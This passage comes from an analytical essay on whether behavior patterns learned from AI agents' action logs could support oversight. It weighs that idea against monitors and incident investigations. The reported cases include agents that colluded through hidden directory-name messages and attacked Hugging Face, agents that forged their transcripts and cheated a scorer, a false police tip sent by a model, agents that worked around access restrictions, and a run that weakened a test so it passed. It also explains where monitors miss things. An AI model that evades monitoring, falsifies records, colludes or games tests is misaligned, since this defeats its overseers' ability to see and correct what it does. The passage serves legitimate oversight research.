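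The syllables have since become a standard unit for studying this region. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, for example, calculates how each neuron's activity changes during each of 62 syllables. But the syllables still depend on what the camera records. *Q&A*, an introduction to the method, notes that a camera above the arena captures only the top two-thirds of the mouse's body, so the data omit many aspects of behavior. The choice of camera limits which syllables the method can find, much as the event alphabet limits the possible atoms.

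We also have less reason to expect natural units in an agent's behavior than in a mouse's. A mouse's movements fall into short blocks that are visible in the raw video, and its body and brain constrain the order of those movements. An agent's frequent sequences may instead come from its scaffold, as in Agentless.

Researchers can record all the activations of a model with public weights and change them precisely, which is impossible in a mouse. They could learn atoms from the agent's actions alone, then look for activation features that become active just before an atom begins. These features would have to predict the atom better than the preceding events do, because the model has read the whole trace so far and its activations may simply reflect that. Researchers would then suppress the features during new runs and check whether the behavior becomes rarer while the agent's other behavior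 stays the same. No published study seems to have done this with atoms learned from tool calls.

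## Would behavior features help people oversee agents?

Behavior features would probably be most useful for choosing which runs to read and for noticing how an agent has changed. They seem less suited to warning people during a run, and after an incident they could supply only part of what investigators need. There are no published tests of a sparse dictionary, so the evidence comes from other tools and from real incidents. A dictionary would also have to compete with existing methods.

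| Job | What a sparse code would supply | Main competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which runs to read | Runs with rare atoms or unusual combinations | A language model that reads every run |
| Searching for a known pattern | Runs in which a named atom is active | A written rule or text search |
| Noticing change after a model update | Atoms that the new version uses more or less | Counts of actions and pairs |
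| Warning during a run | The atoms active so far, as input to a risk score | A classifier trained on past runs |
| Reconstructing an incident | A timeline of atoms for each agent | A language model that reads the whole trace |

### Finding the runs worth reading

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. At ten minutes each, people would need about 1.5 million hours to review just the flagged transcripts.

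Reading a random sample of runs is quick but often misses rare behaviors. Someone who reads 30 random runs has a 74% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 1% of them. With a dictionary of 200 atoms, the same person could read one run per atom, or the 30 runs whose codes differ most. Either method would find the behavior more reliably if the dictionary had an atom for it. A language model can read every run instead, but this costs more and the model can make mistakes.

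Once people know what to look for, it is hard to improve on a text search. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents wrote their messages as directory names in a package server's cache and began each name with "zz". A search for the cache's name followed by those two letters found 1,196 transcripts. METR traced 100 random messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in its full set of about 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of the main message board's activity.

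Someone had to know about the message board before searching for it. A dictionary might have helped people discover it, because a few percent of the agents took part, which is common enough for the dictionary to learn an atom for the behavior. The atom would probably have represented something like "create a directory, list directories", repeated many times, and a reader could have opened a few of those runs. But counting new directories per agent might have led to the same runs.

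### What changed in the new version?

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehavior in a coding assistant that thousands of developers at Meta use. The researchers read hundreds of sessions that users had disliked, defined four categories of misbehavior, and had a language model check about 43,000 sessions for each category. The model found at least one of the four in 29% of sessions. The researchers required at least 80% of the model's detections for each category to be correct, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

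The table compares two models in the same assistant.

| Misbehavior | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Kept failing to use a tool correctly | 11.0% | 11.1% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. An overall rate of misbehavior would have hidden the increase in loops, so tracking behaviors separately is useful. If developers gave Opus 4.5 harder tasks, though, that could explain part of the increase.

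Only two of these categories, loops and repeated tool errors, are visible in a log of actions. A simple counter can detect repeated errors and one sign of a loop, which is the same or a similar call three times in a row. Recognizing the other two categories requires knowing what the user asked for. In one session, the user asked for a thorough review with a particular review tool, but the agent gathered the changes and read the code itself, which would look like ordinary work to someone who hadn't seen the request.

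A dictionary helps here because nobody has to define the categories first. Developers could run the old and new versions on the same tasks, compare the average weight of every atom, and read examples of those that changed most. They would need a second set of runs to confirm the differences, since some atoms would appear to change by chance. They could do the same with pair counts.

### Warnings before the end

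*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor can predict failure while an agent is still working. The traces came from four benchmarks and covered 17 agent implementations and 39 models. The monitor converts the recorded text of each step, including its action, arguments and result, into 4,096 word weights. A small network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event categories, which it learns from the outcomes of past runs. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier events, estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.

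With a threshold intended to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. It ranked risky moments better than four older methods in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning period. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

The learned categories did not improve the warnings. When the researchers gave the word weights directly to the second network, its score for ranking risky moments rose by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Sorting steps into a few categories discards information, and a sparse code might discard less because it can describe a step in several ways at once.

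The categories did make the monitor easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues used them to build state machines that averaged 5.0 to 32.3 states and kept 90.9% of the network's score. In one example, two agents began a phone repair the same way. The successful agent then changed the phone's network mode, while the other repeated the same repairs and gave up. A reviewer can see where their paths separate, but the states have no names and the reviewer still has to read the steps.

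Predicting failure is also the wrong goal for much of oversight. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for shop assistants, such as canceling only orders that are still pending. Of 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of 94 failed runs. A monitor trained to predict failure would treat those 21 successful runs as examples of safe behavior. The rules caught them by referring to specific tools, orders and payment methods, which the learned categories did not represent.

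Warnings are most valuable if they change what the agent does next. In *Wink*, a language model checks the session at regular intervals and sends the agent a correction when it detects misbehavior. Agents stopped the misbehavior after a single correction in 91% of 5,194 sessions, as judged by a language model. Some agents would have stopped anyway, so a 15-day experiment in which half the traffic received corrections is better evidence. Tool failures, token use and interventions by engineers all fell significantly in that half.

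A dictionary atom can become fully active too late for a monitor to prevent the behavior. For example, an atom for "submit after an untested edit" becomes fully active only when the agent submits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts earlier. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

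The order of calls can also show that harm is possible without showing that it is happening. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an assistant's stored notes to email private files to a stranger. If the assistant reads its notes through a tool, a successful attack leaves the sequence "read notes, send email" in the log, but so does an honest request to write to a client about yesterday's meeting. If the scaffold inserts the notes into the prompt automatically, the log contains no reading step. An overseer could use an atom for this sequence to find runs that an attack could have affected, but not to reliably detect attacks.

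### Seven questions about 1,200 agents

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR did not test whether action patterns alone could answer them, so the last column of the table is an inference from the evidence METR used.

| Question | Evidence needed | Would action patterns be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they meant for release? | Company records | No |
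| What instructions did the agents have? | Prompts, and messages from other agents | No |
| What were the key actions, in order? | Actions, targets and times | Mostly |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Written reasoning | No |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Actions, outputs, messages and reasoning | Partly |
| Did they collaborate, and how? | Who wrote and read each message, and its content | Partly |
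| Did the test itself contribute? | Task difficulty, participation and reasoning | Partly |

A dictionary would have been most useful for working out the order of events. METR charted when each agent found the message board, first wrote to it and joined the attack. It relied heavily on language models, partly because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and spent roughly $400,000 on API credits over six days. The models made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and METR did not notice for some time. If the alphabet recorded which server each action targeted, atoms with positions in the trace could have provided a cheaper timeline that was easier to check.

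Language models also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they reviewed. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change and described it as temporary diagnostics. The model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. An agent's excuses cannot affect an atom learned from actions alone, but it would show only that the agent had proposed a code change.

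The agents' actions would have revealed little about why they attacked, because agents with different motives could upload the same malicious files and download the same private data. METR had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 in task solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping their peers. Even with the agents' written reasoning, accounts of the motive differ. METR concluded that the main aim was to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

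Simple counts did help explain the test's role. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with apparently impossible tasks were therefore much more likely to look for ways to cheat. An investigator could calculate these percentages from task results and a list of participants, without a dictionary.

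Some agents learned to falsify their transcripts by making one command appear while another ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its dataset. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible. A more careful forgery would give a dictionary false events to learn from. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

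### One false tip

In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a single form, a false tip about an unsolved murder, to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's October report on the incident. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

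To understand what went wrong, investigators needed to know where the form went, what it said and whether that was true. The actions were probably just opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it, which would look the same on a harmless site. An alphabet that marked police or government websites could have drawn attention to the run, but so could a rule that flags every submission to such a site. Neither would show that the tip was invented, because that requires comparing its text with the page and the task.

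Action patterns might do better on some other incidents in Bot Mutiny, which describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. If the alphabet includes results, an atom could represent "access refused, try another route, access granted". This pattern could appear on many websites, so it might be worth learning. It would also match an agent that finds a public copy of a file after a failed download, so a person would still have to check what the restriction was for.

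An agent's beliefs are harder to infer from its actions. In Anthropic's assessment of several earlier incidents, one recurring problem was that Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that thinks a company is simulated and one that knows it is real could send the same requests, but developers would need to correct them differently, for example by giving the first clearer information about its environment and training the second against harmful actions.

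### Alarms that read actions and alarms that read reasoning

OpenAI's action-based alarms fired before the Hugging Face breach but did not prevent it. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and an earlier improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Another alert followed an outage on July 5, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability it found before restarting the tests on July 7. The breach took place from July 11 to 13. On July 19, unusual account activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own agents' role.

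OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the agents were often explicit about cheating. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, with the benefit of hindsight, and gives no false-alarm rate. The June alert also shows that early detection is not enough if people do not recognize how serious the problem is.

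Another test suggests that a capable monitor can infer a lot from an agent's actions. OpenAI took a second model, which normally reviews tool calls that need extra permissions, and applied it to runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. To measure how much the agent's reasoning adds, researchers would have to give the same monitor the same runs with and without the reasoning, and compare detections at an equal false-alarm rate.

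Written reasoning may also become less informative. METR found that the agents wanted to alter their recorded actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might write less. Companies also often treat raw reasoning as confidential, and OpenAI let METR publish only thirty raw excerpts. Action logs are therefore worth monitoring even if reasoning is the better source today, and a mismatch between the two would be a good reason to read the run.

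### When a dangerous act happens once

The most serious acts may be too rare to get an atom. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic review of 141,006 test runs, in which six runs, or about one in 23,500, compromised real organizations. If each run has 50 windows, the harmful act occupies one window in each of the six runs, and a dedicated atom reduces the squared error in each of those windows by 3, the atom would reduce the total error by 18. A different atom that reduces the squared error by only 0.001 in each of 1% of all windows would reduce the total by about 70. The algorithm would choose the second atom, even if it only separated two versions of an ordinary habit.

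Researchers could reserve atoms for acts they already fear, but a written rule would work as well for those. The dictionary could also help detect a dangerous act without having an atom for it. If it reconstructs normal behavior well, a dangerous run may produce a large reconstruction error, ‖x − Dz‖², which can be used to trigger an alarm.

This works only if dangerous behavior consists of unusual events or unusual combinations. For example, suppose a dictionary has a single atom for a routine repair, S R E T U (search, read, edit, test, submit), and D stands for deleting a log. The table shows the error that remains when x counts adjacent pairs and the atom's weight is chosen to minimize the error, without a sparsity penalty.

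| Run | What the agent does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| S R E T U | Weakens an existing test so that it passes | 0 |
| S R E T D U | Repairs the bug, then deletes a log | 2.75 |
| S T R E R T U | Tests first, repairs the bug, rereads the file and tests again | 5 |

The error is largest for the most careful agent and zero for the one that tampered with a test. A larger dictionary would fit the careful run better, but it still could not distinguish the tampered run from an honest one with the same symbols. The false police tip could go undetected for the same reason if the model often filled in forms. As in the base-rate calculation for human users, even a small share of odd but harmless runs can far outnumber the few dangerous ones.

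*PrefixGuard* offers some indirect evidence on alarms of this kind. One of its baselines, principal component analysis, reconstructs action counts from a few common patterns and uses the squared error as a risk score. It caught most failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended, possibly because the counts grow as a run gets longer and the error grows with them. This evidence is indirect because the method is not a sparse dictionary and the runs were failures rather than dangerous acts. An alarm at the end of a run is too late to stop a harmful submission, but it could shorten the time until someone notices, if the run looks unusual at all. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it.
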